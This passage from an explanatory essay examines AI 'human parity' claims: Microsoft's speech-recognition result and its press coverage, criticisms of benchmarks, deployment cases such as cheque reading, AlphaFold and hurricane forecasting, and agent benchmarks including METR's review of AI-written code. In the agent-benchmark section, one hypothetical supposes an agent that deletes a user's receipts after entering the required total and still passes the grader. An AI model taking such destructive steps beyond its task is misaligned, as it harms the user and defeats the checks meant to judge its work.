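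DARPA had good reason to want a score. For decades it had given leading AI laboratories large grants with few conditions. In the 1980s, managers of its computing programme often lacked the expertise to judge the work and relied partly on how nervous the presenters looked, according to a history cited in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024). Speech researcher John Makhoul recalls in *The 1st Workshop on Benchmarking* (2021) that a 1987 DARPA workshop compared a rule-based method with one that learned from data. Researchers argued over how to score the two and soon settled on word error rate.

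The method let newcomers join without collecting their own data, and it gave DARPA evidence of steady progress long before there was a product to sell. Some researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. As systems improved, the agency funded harder tasks, which Xiong and colleagues list as commands with a small vocabulary, newspaper articles read aloud, broadcast news and finally telephone conversations. In 1995 a good system still got about half the words wrong on Switchboard calls. Twenty years later IBM's error rate was 8.0%, though on different test calls. Liberman credits this kind of competition with making speech recognition and translation workable through many small improvements, without any major breakthrough.

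Other fields copied the method. In 1993 the US government began a programme for face recognition, a field where few researchers had previously tested their systems on the same pictures. DARPA also became stricter. One researcher interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) described the agency's attitude under Anthony Tether, its director from 2001, as "show me the metrics."

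Later, universities and companies set up their own contests. The ImageNet competition ran from 2010 to 2017, and in 2018 researchers launched GLUE, a set of English-language tasks with a public leaderboard. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) contrast these with the early contests. DARPA wanted speech transcribed, so a transcription contest had an obvious use. ImageNet and GLUE served no particular user, and people came to treat them as measures of seeing and understanding in general.

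### The human score as a finishing line

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four components of a benchmark, and a human score is not one of them. Researchers can rank machines without testing people, and on Switchboard they did so for years with only an undocumented estimate of human performance.

A leaderboard has no natural end, because another team may beat the best system next month. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes AI evaluation as a competitive practice. A human score gives the competition an end point, so people who have worked on a problem for decades can announce that they have solved it. Microsoft wrote in 2017 that human parity in speech recognition had been a research goal for 25 years.

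A claim that a system performs as well as a person also needs no explanation. In September 2016 Microsoft reported a record error rate of 6.3% on Switchboard, and in October it reported 5.9%. Few people outside the field could have said why the 0.4-point drop mattered.

Authors benefit from announcing human parity because only one team can reach it first, so the result stands out from the small gains that many teams can report. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes Koch and Peterson's argument that improving proven methods a little at a time is the safest choice when prestigious publications require a record score.

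Comparing AI with humans helps companies sell products. In its 2016 announcement, Microsoft named the Xbox and its assistant Cortana among the products that would benefit, and twice credited its own software toolkit, which outside developers could download. Some companies have gone further by cheating on tests, a practice older than modern AI. In the 1980s, some computer makers wrote software that recognised popular speed tests and treated them specially. Raji and colleagues report that Baidu, the Chinese search company, cheated on ImageNet in 2015 to strengthen its marketing.

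A system can also reach parity because the estimate of human performance changes. In September 2016, Microsoft's speech recognition system had an error rate of 6.3%, while researchers usually cited 4% for humans. A month later, the system's error rate had fallen to 5.9%, and Microsoft's new measurement of people put the human rate at 5.9% too. Microsoft was right to replace the 4% figure, which nobody could trace to any data. But the change in the human rate closed more than four fifths of the gap, which few readers of the headlines would have guessed.

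### From the paper to the headlines

The abstract of Microsoft's paper compared the system with professional transcribers and gave the transcribers' error rates on both Switchboard and CallHome. In October 2016, Language Log's *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* reproduced a version that also included a sentence describing the result as the first report of human parity for conversational speech. By February 2017, the researchers had removed that sentence and added the system's error rates.

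Microsoft's announcement compared the software with "a person" in its first sentence and mentioned professional transcribers only in the second. The company gave only the error rate on the Switchboard test, 5.9%, and left out the CallHome test, where both people and the software had error rates almost twice as high. Xuedong Huang, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, called the result "an historic achievement".

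Most reporters used Huang's quotation and the lower error rate. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s speech recognition is now just as accurate as humans* (2016) referred to robots that transcribe as well as people. The 5.9% human error rate came from one vendor's staff transcribing one set of calls, with a second worker correcting every transcript, but Engadget's *Microsoft's speech recognition engine listens as well as a human* (2016) said that people miss 5.9% of a conversation on average when they transcribe it in one go. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft says its speech recognition AI is a match for any human* (2016) raised the possibility of a "death knell for stenographers everywhere". Futurism's *Microsoft’s Speech Recognition Tech Is Officially as Accurate as Humans* called the result official, although Microsoft had run the comparison itself.

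Other coverage was more careful. BigDATAwire's *Microsoft Claims Speech Recognition ‘Parity’* (2016) put "parity" in quotation marks. Popular Science's *A Speech Recognition System Has Reached Human Parity* quoted the paper on how the machine confused "uh-huh" with "uh". Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft’s Speech Recognition Tech Achieves Human Parity* added "Sort Of" to its headline. Its reporter noticed in the paper's error counts that humans and the machine made different mistakes, a difference that Mansfield and colleagues later examined in detail. The reporter also warned that equal error rates might not mean equally readable transcripts.

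| Text | Broadest description of the people matched | Human error rates given |
|---|---|---|
| Paper by Xiong and colleagues | "professional transcriptionists" | 5.9% and 11.3% |
| Announcement by Microsoft | "a person" | 5.9% |
| Engadget | "a human" | 5.9% |
| SiliconANGLE | "any human" | 5.9% |
| Popular Science | "two people having a conversation" | 5.9% |
| Tom's Hardware | "human transcribers" | 5.9% and 11.3% |

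In this case, Microsoft exaggerated more than the press did. Before reporters covered the result, the company had already described the professional transcribers as "a person" and left out the harder calls. Most reporters stayed fairly close to what Microsoft had given them. The researchers share some of the blame, since the title of their paper, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, has no qualification.

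Experts were impressed too. On Language Log, Liberman called the result "an important and impressive milestone", but noted that harder tasks remained and that some errors matter more than others. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum said in a comment that he had never expected to see it. Another commenter, Jochen Leidner, asked people not to oversell it, to avoid a "speech recognition winter", an allusion to the AI winters, when funding collapsed after researchers had promised too much.

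### What critics say about benchmarks

Raji and colleagues argue that no finite dataset can measure a general ability such as understanding language. They compare benchmarks used for this purpose to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. Their evidence mostly concerns how researchers chose what to include. About 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States, and just over 2% from China and India combined. GLUE's creators asked colleagues for suggestions, received about 30, and dropped some for reasons such as licensing problems and awkward file formats. Yet in January 2021 Microsoft described beating the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, as "an important milestone toward general AI."

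Moritz Hardt, a machine learning researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives the best reply in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He accepts most of the criticisms but argues that rankings of systems carry over surprisingly well from one dataset to another. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from messy web images, making it the same size as ImageNet but as different as possible in other ways. When they trained the best-known ImageNet systems on it from scratch, the systems ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. A narrow benchmark can therefore be a good guide to which method is better in general.

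Parity claims remain in doubt despite this reply, because Hardt adds that the scores themselves do not carry over. A parity claim depends on where people rank against the machines, and people's scores can change differently from machines' scores. In the ImageNet re-test by Shankar and colleagues, the best system dropped below all five people on new photographs, because only the machines' scores fell. A benchmark can therefore reliably rank two systems without reliably comparing either of them with a person.

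Koch and Peterson argue that competing on accuracy alone favoured methods that improve with more data and computing power, and pushed aside work on systems that are easier to explain or cheaper to run. They draw on 45 interviews and an analysis of 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018, and conclude that deep learning grew at the expense of other approaches. They concede that the field's most dramatic progress came after it adopted benchmarks, and largely because of them. But a less accurate method can still be better for a hospital that has to explain its decisions, so lower accuracy is not always a reason to abandon a method, and a contest with a single score doesn't reward being easier to explain.

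An older criticism is that people infer too much from early success. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on computers and language in the 1950s, used the name "fallacy of the first step" for the belief that a machine that does some simple thing people do must be on the way to doing the rest. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the idea and liked to quote his brother Stuart, who compared this belief to claiming that the first primate to climb a tree had taken a step towards the moon.

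Early AI programs could solve small puzzles, but each extra piece or move multiplied the number of possibilities, so methods that worked on puzzles failed on full-sized problems. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

Speech recognition is a strong counterexample. Pierce thought that a machine for typing general speech was "simply impossible" unless it had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language, but engineers built one anyway through small steps. Pullum had expected the machine to need an analysis of grammar first, and acknowledged that the engineers had managed without one. So a first step does sometimes lead to the goal, and we can find out whether it will by checking whether gains on the test bring gains elsewhere. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test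 and found that gains on the original did carry over. Even then, steady gains don't show how much progress is still needed, and a parity announcement encourages people to think that none is.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to names that overstate what programs do. GLUE, for example, stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation, but it consists mostly of classifying English sentences and pairs of sentences. If its makers had called it Assorted English Sentence Tasks, a machine that beat people at it would have attracted much less attention for the same achievement. Such names are defensible among specialists, who know what the tests contain, and critics can use an ambitious name to decide what to check. When researchers called a test "reading comprehension", others soon asked whether the systems comprehended anything. But most people who hear of a benchmark learn only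 its name and the winner.

### How quickly corrections came

An advantage of parity claims is that they can be proved wrong. Microsoft specified the recordings, the scoring rule and the human error rate, so within months IBM could hire its own transcribers and report a different figure. The same announcement contained a prediction of "a truly intelligent assistant", which nobody could test in this way. Pierce had complained that speech research produced "an experience, not an experiment". The parity paper clearly met his standard for an experiment, even in the part that IBM disputed.

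Correction was also quick in translation, where two groups challenged Microsoft's 2018 claim that same year using translations the company had released. The 2015 claim about images took longer to correct, as researchers didn't test people and machines together on old and new photographs until 2020. The difference is probably due partly to effort. IBM had a competing system and only had to pay a few transcribers, whereas Shankar's labellers trained for two months.

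Correcting one parity claim doesn't necessarily make the next one less appealing. In August 2017, Microsoft announced another milestone after its system had also matched IBM's lower figure for human error on Switchboard. Xconomy's *Microsoft Can Recognize Speech as Well as Humans on Switchboard Task* reported that "the bar for human parity has been moved" and named the test in its headline, which most outlets had not done the year before. Some Microsoft researchers also became more critical. In 2021, Nan Duan of Microsoft Research Asia and two colleagues gave a talk called "Really Reaching Human Parity?" about reading tests that used unrepresentative data and didn't check whether systems could cope with altered texts.

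### Who controls evaluation now

IBM could challenge Microsoft's human score without access to Microsoft's system. But outsiders who want to check a current AI model's performance usually need its developer's cooperation, or at least must accept its terms of use. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) argues that these terms, together with programmes that give researchers computing power, influence who can produce credible findings about AI. It cites earlier work on how relying on a company's resources can compromise researchers' independence even if the company censors nothing.

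A few organisations also account for most of the influence of language-model benchmarks, according to *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025). Some concentration is useful because systems are easier to compare on the same test. But weaknesses that the leading organisations overlook, such as poor performance in languages they don't test, may not show up in anyone's scores.

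Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a simple model of why benchmarks wear out:

score = true quality + bias + noise / validity

Here, bias is anything that predictably shifts the score, such as training on the test questions. Validity is how well the questions distinguish between the best current systems. When validity halves, the noise in the scores doubles. If every leading system answers the same 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, only the other 50 can distinguish one system from another, or from an expert who also gets those 950 right. A few mistakes in the answer key could then decide a claim of human parity.

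Replacing questions that no longer test AI systems well takes experts who can write harder ones, and Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost rises faster and faster as systems improve. Whoever pays for the new questions gets only part of the benefit, because everyone who relies on the scores gains too. Their model therefore predicts that private organisations will spend too little on good tests. It also explains why controlling a benchmark is valuable, since whoever does so can influence the public account of how fast AI is progressing. The evidence that experts are scarce comes from micro1, a platform that deals in such work and has an interest in that conclusion, but the argument about incentives doesn't depend on that evidence.

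Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the questions secret and replacing them regularly, while publishing the procedures. Later systems can train on any questions an organisation publishes. But it can publish how it chose, paid and instructed the people who took the test without helping those systems, and readers can then judge whether the human score was fair.

Companies still announce comparisons with people, and some are much easier to check than others. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it named the test and gave both the system's score and the human score. The "human-level dexterity" that Google DeepMind advertises for its robots is harder to assess, because the phrase could refer to threading a needle or stacking boxes. Executives have also begun to talk about reliability, which such comparisons leave out. According to Esposito and Zhang, the head of Anthropic has said that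 current systems are not reliable enough to work entirely on their own where mistakes have very serious consequences, and the head of Nvidia has called reliability the decisive factor in whether businesses adopt AI.

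## How general the pattern is

Even if the accounts of drive-throughs, robotaxis and eye clinics are accurate, they may not form a pattern. People may remember these episodes because they disappointed. Suppose researchers make 100 parity claims and 20 of the systems then run into trouble. If journalists write about 15 of those 20 but only 5 of the 80 that worked, three quarters of the stories will be about trouble, although the true rate is one in five.

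Failures can also be undercounted, because a company whose system fails in private trials may drop it without telling anyone. Nobody keeps a register of parity claims and their outcomes, so it's hard to say which bias is larger.

Nearly every new technology has problems in use, and some of these AI systems would have had problems even if nobody had compared them with people. The word "difficulty" is also broad enough to cover a complaint about almost any product.

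The best way to avoid stretching the term "deployment difficulty" is to fix its definition as withdrawal, restriction, long delay or unplanned human checking after a parity claim. A lower score on a new test doesn't count. This definition excludes several well-known disappointments. The ImageNet systems did worse on new photographs, but they were research systems that nobody had deployed. Later tests overturned Microsoft's translation claim but didn't show that a product had failed. Alibaba was already using its reading technology before it announced parity. Google's eye screening in Thailand does qualify, because the team had to add specialist reviews that it hadn't planned.

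It also helps to look at systems that went into use quickly or well.

### Reading cheques

In the 1990s, engineers at AT&T built a system that used a neural network to read the amounts on cheques. Banks considered an automatic reader worth buying if it read half of all cheques correctly, got less than 1% wrong and passed the rest to staff. The engineers were therefore aiming at a deployment threshold far below human performance.

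The system found the places on a cheque where the amount might be, cut the writing into possible characters, and chose the most plausible amount. It also estimated how likely that amount was to be right, and if the estimate was too low, it rejected the cheque and left it for staff to read. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, it read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%. Its predecessor had the same error rate but rejected 31%.

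In an independent test in 1995, the system did better than other commercial readers. American banks began using it in June 1996, and it was soon reading millions of cheques a day.

The 17% of cheques that went to staff is close to the one in five McDonald's orders that needed help. But a rejected cheque can wait until a clerk is free, while a drive-through customer needs help right away. The banks had also planned for rejected cheques from the start, so the rejections don't count as a deployment difficulty.

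### Predicting protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring that shape in a laboratory often took a year or more. Every two years, a contest called CASP asks teams to predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so no system can have seen the answers. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did so well that many scientists considered the problem solved. The comparison was with laboratory measurement, since nobody can work out a protein's shape by looking at its amino acid sequence.

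DeepMind and a European research institute opened a public database of predicted protein structures in 2021, and a year later it covered more than 200 million proteins. *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 3 million users in over 190 countries. That figure is the developer's own and may include people who looked up a protein once.

Better evidence of usefulness comes from Innovation Growth Lab's *AI in Science*, a study that DeepMind supported but did not control. Hassabis and colleagues report its finding that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. The lab calls its findings inconclusive, and the researchers who adopted AlphaFold may already have been unusually productive. Still, AlphaFold apparently didn't put experimenters out of work. A predicted structure can help them interpret their measurements, which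 then test the prediction.

AlphaFold became a routine research tool within about a year, but predicting a protein's structure is only part of developing a drug. A company also has to find a molecule that is safe and effective in patients, and a correct protein structure doesn't show whether a molecule is either.

### Forecasting hurricanes

In June 2025 Google DeepMind launched a website with forecasts from an AI model. The company claimed that the model predicted hurricanes' paths and strength at least as accurately as traditional methods, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind is sharing its AI forecasts with the National Weather Service*. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center were already using the model, and Google presented it as support for them rather than a replacement.

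Forecasters find out within days whether they were right. After each season, the center measures how far each predicted position was from the storm's actual position, and compares this error with that of a simple model, which uses only the storm's recent motion and the behaviour of past storms:

skill = 100% × (simple model's error − forecast's error) / simple model's error

In 2025 the center's official two-day forecasts of Atlantic storms' positions had a skill of 72%, meaning their average error was 28% of the simple model's. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecast Verification Report* that only DeepMind's model did better than the official forecasts, by a small margin and only up to three days ahead. (The comparison leaves out the season's first two storms, when the model wasn't yet available.) Hogsett says in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science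 Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the official forecast surpasses any individual model, but in the center's 2025 figures DeepMind's model was an exception up to three days ahead.

The model's lead grew in 2026. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, by 6 September, it had beaten the official forecasts of storms' paths by up to 30% five days ahead and matched them on storms' strength. These results cover the Atlantic and much of the Pacific. According to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), the Atlantic had only one hurricane that season, so most were in the Pacific.

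Hurricane Isaias hit Florida in October. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that DeepMind's model placed the landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models first pointed to Louisiana. But DeepMind's model predicted the storm's strength less accurately than the center's blended forecast.

Forecasters lost to a model whose output they could see partly because they knowingly give up some accuracy for consistency. Before Hurricane Lowell reached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest errors, but its early forecasts shifted far more than the official ones. Consistency matters because a mayor who orders an evacuation at noon and cancels it at six will find it harder to persuade people to leave the next time. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) quotes Dan Brown,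 the center's operations chief, as saying that specialists still decide which models best suit a storm and how to blend them.

The center also found a weaker system in its checks. In 2025 an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts beat the official forecasts of storms' paths but had no skill at predicting their strength, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). A headline saying that AI beats human forecasters would have been true of the paths, but dangerous for anyone using it to decide whether a roof would hold. In August 2026 the model's developers introduced a correction that, on the previous year's storms, cut the errors in predicted strength to a third of their previous size.

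DeepMind's success does not appear to be luck on a familiar test. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The 2025 and 2026 seasons then served as two more tests, on new storms that human forecasters were also working on. By the report's fixed definition, the model has had no deployment difficulty. In 2026 the center added it to some of the combined forecasts that its specialists consult.

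### When the test is the use

For some tasks, a system that passes the test has already done the job, so these cases don't count for or against the pattern. Chess has the same board and rules in a championship match as in any other game, so when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, it also showed that it could play chess in practice. Computer-checked mathematics is similar. A program called a proof checker verifies every step of a proof, and once it accepts the proof, mathematicians can rely on the theorem, though they still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

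### What the quick successes share

Cheque reading, protein prediction and hurricane forecasting have four things in common. The inputs in use were much like those in the test. Users could check results with little effort or soon afterwards. A single failure usually did little harm. People already had a procedure that could use the output. Banks had clerks for difficult cheques, biologists had experiments to plan, and hurricane specialists were already comparing a dozen models.

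A wrong hurricane warning can kill people, but the specialists never had to rely on one model, so a bad forecast from DeepMind usually meant only that they gave more weight to the others. Workflow design can therefore limit the harm from a model's failures even when the stakes are high. In Thailand, the workflow made failures worse, because a blurred photograph could mean a long journey for the patient.

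These four conditions are a hypothesis, because they come from looking back at only three successes. Other shared features would fit equally well. For example, all three systems produce numbers rather than sentences, and all three went to organisations with experts who understood the task. A proper test would be to use the four conditions to predict which of today's systems will go into use quickly, and later check whether the predictions were right.

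### Slow diffusion

A rival explanation is that important technologies spread slowly however good they are. The standard example is electricity. Edison opened generating stations in New York and London in 1881, and electric motors were driving factory machines about two years later. Yet according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, these motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories by 1900. The share reached about half around 1920.

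The economic historian Paul David explained why factories gained little from electricity at first in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer", which the History News Network summarises. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, with belts and shafts carrying its power to every machine, so the owner stacked the floors around it and everything ran at one speed. Replacing the engine with one big electric motor changed little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the building around the work, which usually meant a new building. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the shift from 1880 to 1930 and argues that saving energy mattered less than getting more output from the same workers and capital. In the 1920s, productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major American manufacturing groups.

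Nobody had overestimated what a motor could do. If AI follows the same course, slow adoption isn't evidence that a parity test was misleading. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI does follow this course. *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes the invention of a method from the building of products and from their spread, and points to a large gap between models and products. The argument doesn't depend on models being weak. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warned readers who had adopted the view for that reason that they might have misunderstood it.

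Slow diffusion explains some of the delays well. In Swedish breast screening, the AI was good enough, but the health service needed years of evidence and a new way to divide up the readings. Slow diffusion is a poor explanation for withdrawals, such as McDonald's removing voice ordering after installing it in more than 100 restaurants. It also didn't cause Waymo's cars to drive into closed freeway lanes.

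The two explanations overlap on the fifth assumption, that doing the task is the same as doing the job. A factory owner who replaced the engine but kept the belts made much the same mistake as a clinic that adds an AI reader but keeps its old referral rules. In both cases the machine does its task, but the benefit depends on reorganising the work around it.

### How fast AI is spreading

Other researchers think AI is spreading too fast for the comparison with electricity to hold. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) states that 40% of American employees used AI at work, twice the share in 2023, and that AI reached in two years a level of use that took the internet about five. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that AI has spread faster in the United States than the internet or the personal computer did.

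Both comparisons depend on the starting date. The safety report counts from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) counts from the release of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, in February 2019. It finds that 39% to 45% of adults were using generative AI five or six years later, about the same share as the internet reached in year five. Home computers took 22 years to reach that share, and electricity took 26.

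Businesses have been slower than their workers to adopt AI. Census Bureau data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* show that the share of American businesses that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The share was about 41% among firms with at least 250 employees (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*) and over 60% among computing and publishing firms (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*).

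In November 2025, the bureau broadened its question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function. The reported share rose from about 10% to about 18%, mostly because of the new wording, so comparisons that span the change need care.

Firms have so far seen little measurable change from using AI. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 95.7% of businesses in the Census survey saw no effect of AI on their number of employees over six months. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of firms that use ChatGPT, concludes that "adoption is only the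 beginning of deployment."

The surveys therefore support both camps, because access to AI has spread quickly but its measured effects have not. The four conditions may help explain this. An employee who asks a chatbot to redraft an email can see at once whether the draft is good, loses a minute if it isn't, and sends it the usual way if it is. A firm that lets the same model approve refunds has none of these advantages, although both count as using AI.

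The past may be a poor guide if AI systems become able to remove the obstacles to deployment themselves, because earlier technologies such as factory motors could not redesign the workplaces that used them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the view that future systems could learn on the job and adapt to each organisation. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. The adoption figures so far can't settle whether AI will follow the earlier pattern, since they mostly describe people using AI as a tool.

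### The episodes compared

The table applies the fixed definition to the main episodes. The times are approximate, because routine use seldom begins on a particular day.

| Episode | Year of claim | Deployment difficulty | Time to routine use | What closed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheque reading | No parity claim; independent test in 1995 | None | 1 year | No gap; staff read rejected cheques as planned |
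| Driving | 2013, from Google's project leader | Long delay, then restrictions | 7 years in part of Phoenix; not yet on California freeways | Small operating domains, many test miles, remote staff |
| Image recognition | 2015 | None on record; weaker on new photographs | No single product to date it by | More varied training data |
| Speech transcription | 2016 | Unclear; many errors for some speakers, invented sentences | 6 years for clear telephone calls, about 10 for some neglected groups | Better systems |
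| Eye screening | 2016 | Unplanned specialist review | Under 9 years, in India | Changes to the workflow |
| Breast screening | 2016, as a forecast about radiologists | Long delay | About 10 years, in parts of Sweden | A randomised trial; a radiologist still reads every scan |
| Reading | 2018 | None on record | Already in use | No gap for customer questions |
| Translation | 2018 | None on record; later tests reversed the claim | Already in use for rough translations | Better systems that translate whole documents |
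| Protein structures | 2020 | None | 1 year | No gap for research |
| Voice ordering | No parity claim; trial began in 2021 | Withdrawn by McDonald's in 2024 | 4 years, in some Taco Bell restaurants | Staff nearby to take over |
| Hurricane forecasts | 2025 | None | Under a year | No gap; specialists blend several models |

Four of the 11 episodes clearly involve a deployment difficulty. Even if the 11 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 69%. The sample is far from random, since most episodes were included because they were famous and three because they went well. Eye screening is the only episode that combines a claim of matching humans on a benchmark with an undisputed deployment difficulty. The driving claim was not based on a shared benchmark, the breast-screening claim was a forecast, and nobody had claimed that the drive-through system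 matched humans.

These cases are too few to establish how often parity claims lead to trouble, or whether the claims themselves make trouble more likely. But one clear failure is enough to show that a parity score doesn't guarantee a smooth deployment, and the hurricane model shows that trouble isn't inevitable. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to list every parity claim made in a given year before knowing how the systems turned out, then follow all of them for perhaps ten years. To test whether the claims make trouble more likely, they would also need a comparison group of similar systems that nobody had compared with people. New hurricane models, for example, usually take years to refine, so a slow start for an AI model would not have been unusual.

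## AI agents: test scores and usable work

People now know how most of the older parity claims turned out. Claims about AI agents are more recent, but researchers have been quick to check whether agents with high scores produce usable work. They have had to repeat the checks every few months because new agents keep doing much better than those just tested.

### How agent benchmarks work

An agent's work consists of changes to files, web pages or programs, so a benchmark for agents needs more than questions and answers. It has four parts. The task is a written instruction. The environment is usually a virtual computer, which researchers can reset to the same starting state before every attempt. The tools let the agent click, type, run commands or edit files. The grader is usually a program that inspects the result. For example, *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives each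 virtual computer a folder of input files, a folder for the agent's work, and a hidden folder of correct solutions for the grader.

An agent might be asked to add up the travel receipts in a folder and enter the total in cell B4 of a spreadsheet. If the grader checks only B4, the agent gets full marks even if it deletes the receipts after entering the right total. But it gets no marks for entering the right total in B5, although most people would find it there at once.

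An agent combines a language model with a harness, which is software such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex that supplies the model's tools. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested each of 18 models in five harnesses. A model's scores in its best and worst harnesses typically differed by about 8 points. A lead of two or three points over people may therefore depend on which harness the developer chose.

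### Three comparisons with people

OSWorld tests whether an agent can operate a desktop computer. It began with 369 tasks, and its makers at XLANG Lab later fixed more than 300 problems to produce OSWorld-Verified. GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on this version in March 2026, against 72.4% for people. The human score predates the repairs and comes from computer science students who had not used the software before, though gentic.news, a site that tracks agents' scores, calls them "expert humans". Some of the students' failures may have come from faults in the tasks, so people might well do better on the repaired version. Whether the human score was fair matters less if newer models have widened GPT-5.4's small lead, which is likely.

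SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems that people reported to open-source software projects. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the agent receives a description of the problem and the code from before it was repaired, and writes a change to the code. The grader then runs tests that failed before the original repair and should now pass, along with tests that passed before the repair and should still pass.

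The original human repair passes both sets of tests by definition, so in a sense people score 100%, but this is little evidence of how a programmer working alone would do. OpenAI points out that such repairs often came out of long exchanges between contributors and maintainers, and that the tests can be too strict because they were written to check one particular repair. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems are flawed. A good programmer who saw only what the agent sees would probably fail some of them too. High scores on SWE-bench therefore don't properly support a claim of parity with humans. In early 2025 the leading models solved 40% to 52% of the problems, according to METR (2026). By that autumn, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could pass the tests on 63 of the 95 problems METR sampled.

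GDPval is the closest of the three to paid work. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's on tasks from 44 occupations, without knowing which is which. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) described GDPval's results as near human parity on tasks common to many professions, such as writing and web research.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect scores on GDPval to rise along with real usefulness. But they note that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that a system could do a whole profession's work. For example, a test might provide a company's accounts and require a summary of the year. An accountant doing this for a client may first have to discover that one branch has sent last year's figures, then persuade someone there to send the right ones. GDPval's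 comparison with humans looks fair for the tasks it covers, but it is doubtful that the results extend to the whole job.

### What maintainers accept

Code that passes its tests still has to satisfy a project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the software and have to look after it later. METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the automated tests. The changes came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub, where they normally do such work, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change.

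The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs in the same way and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had really adopted every one. Maintainers evidently differ in what they will accept, or change their standards over time. METR allowed for this by dividing the acceptance rate for AI changes by the human rate:

adjusted acceptance = share of AI changes accepted / 0.68

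Maintainers accepted roughly a third to a half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. The models' acceptance rates were on average about 35 percentage points below their automated scores, or about 24 points below after an adjustment that raises a 34% acceptance rate to 50%.

Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other parts of the program, which the tests had failed to catch. Others worked but were badly written, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Suppose an agent fixes a fault in how a program reads dates by pasting in 40 lines that already exist elsewhere in the code. The program now works, but whoever next corrects those lines has to change both copies and will probably miss one. As models improved, more of their failures were in code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in this respect,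 while GPT-5 was clearly weaker on quality than the Claude models.

In this case, it was wrong to assume that a benchmark measures the ability it is named after. SWE-bench measures whether a code change makes the tests pass, which is only part of repairing software that other people will maintain.

The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. METR thinks better instructions and feedback could fix many of the problems. The comparison also favored the agents in one way, because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which a project would normally require. The adjustment is also imprecise because it relies on only 47 human repairs. Their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Even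 a rate of 54% would leave a substantial gap.

In an earlier METR trial, open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. This surprised METR's researchers because the models of early 2025 scored well on SWE-bench. Code that passes its tests but needs rewriting would explain part of the slowdown. Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, so neither is good evidence of how much today's agents help programmers.

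### Work a client would pay for

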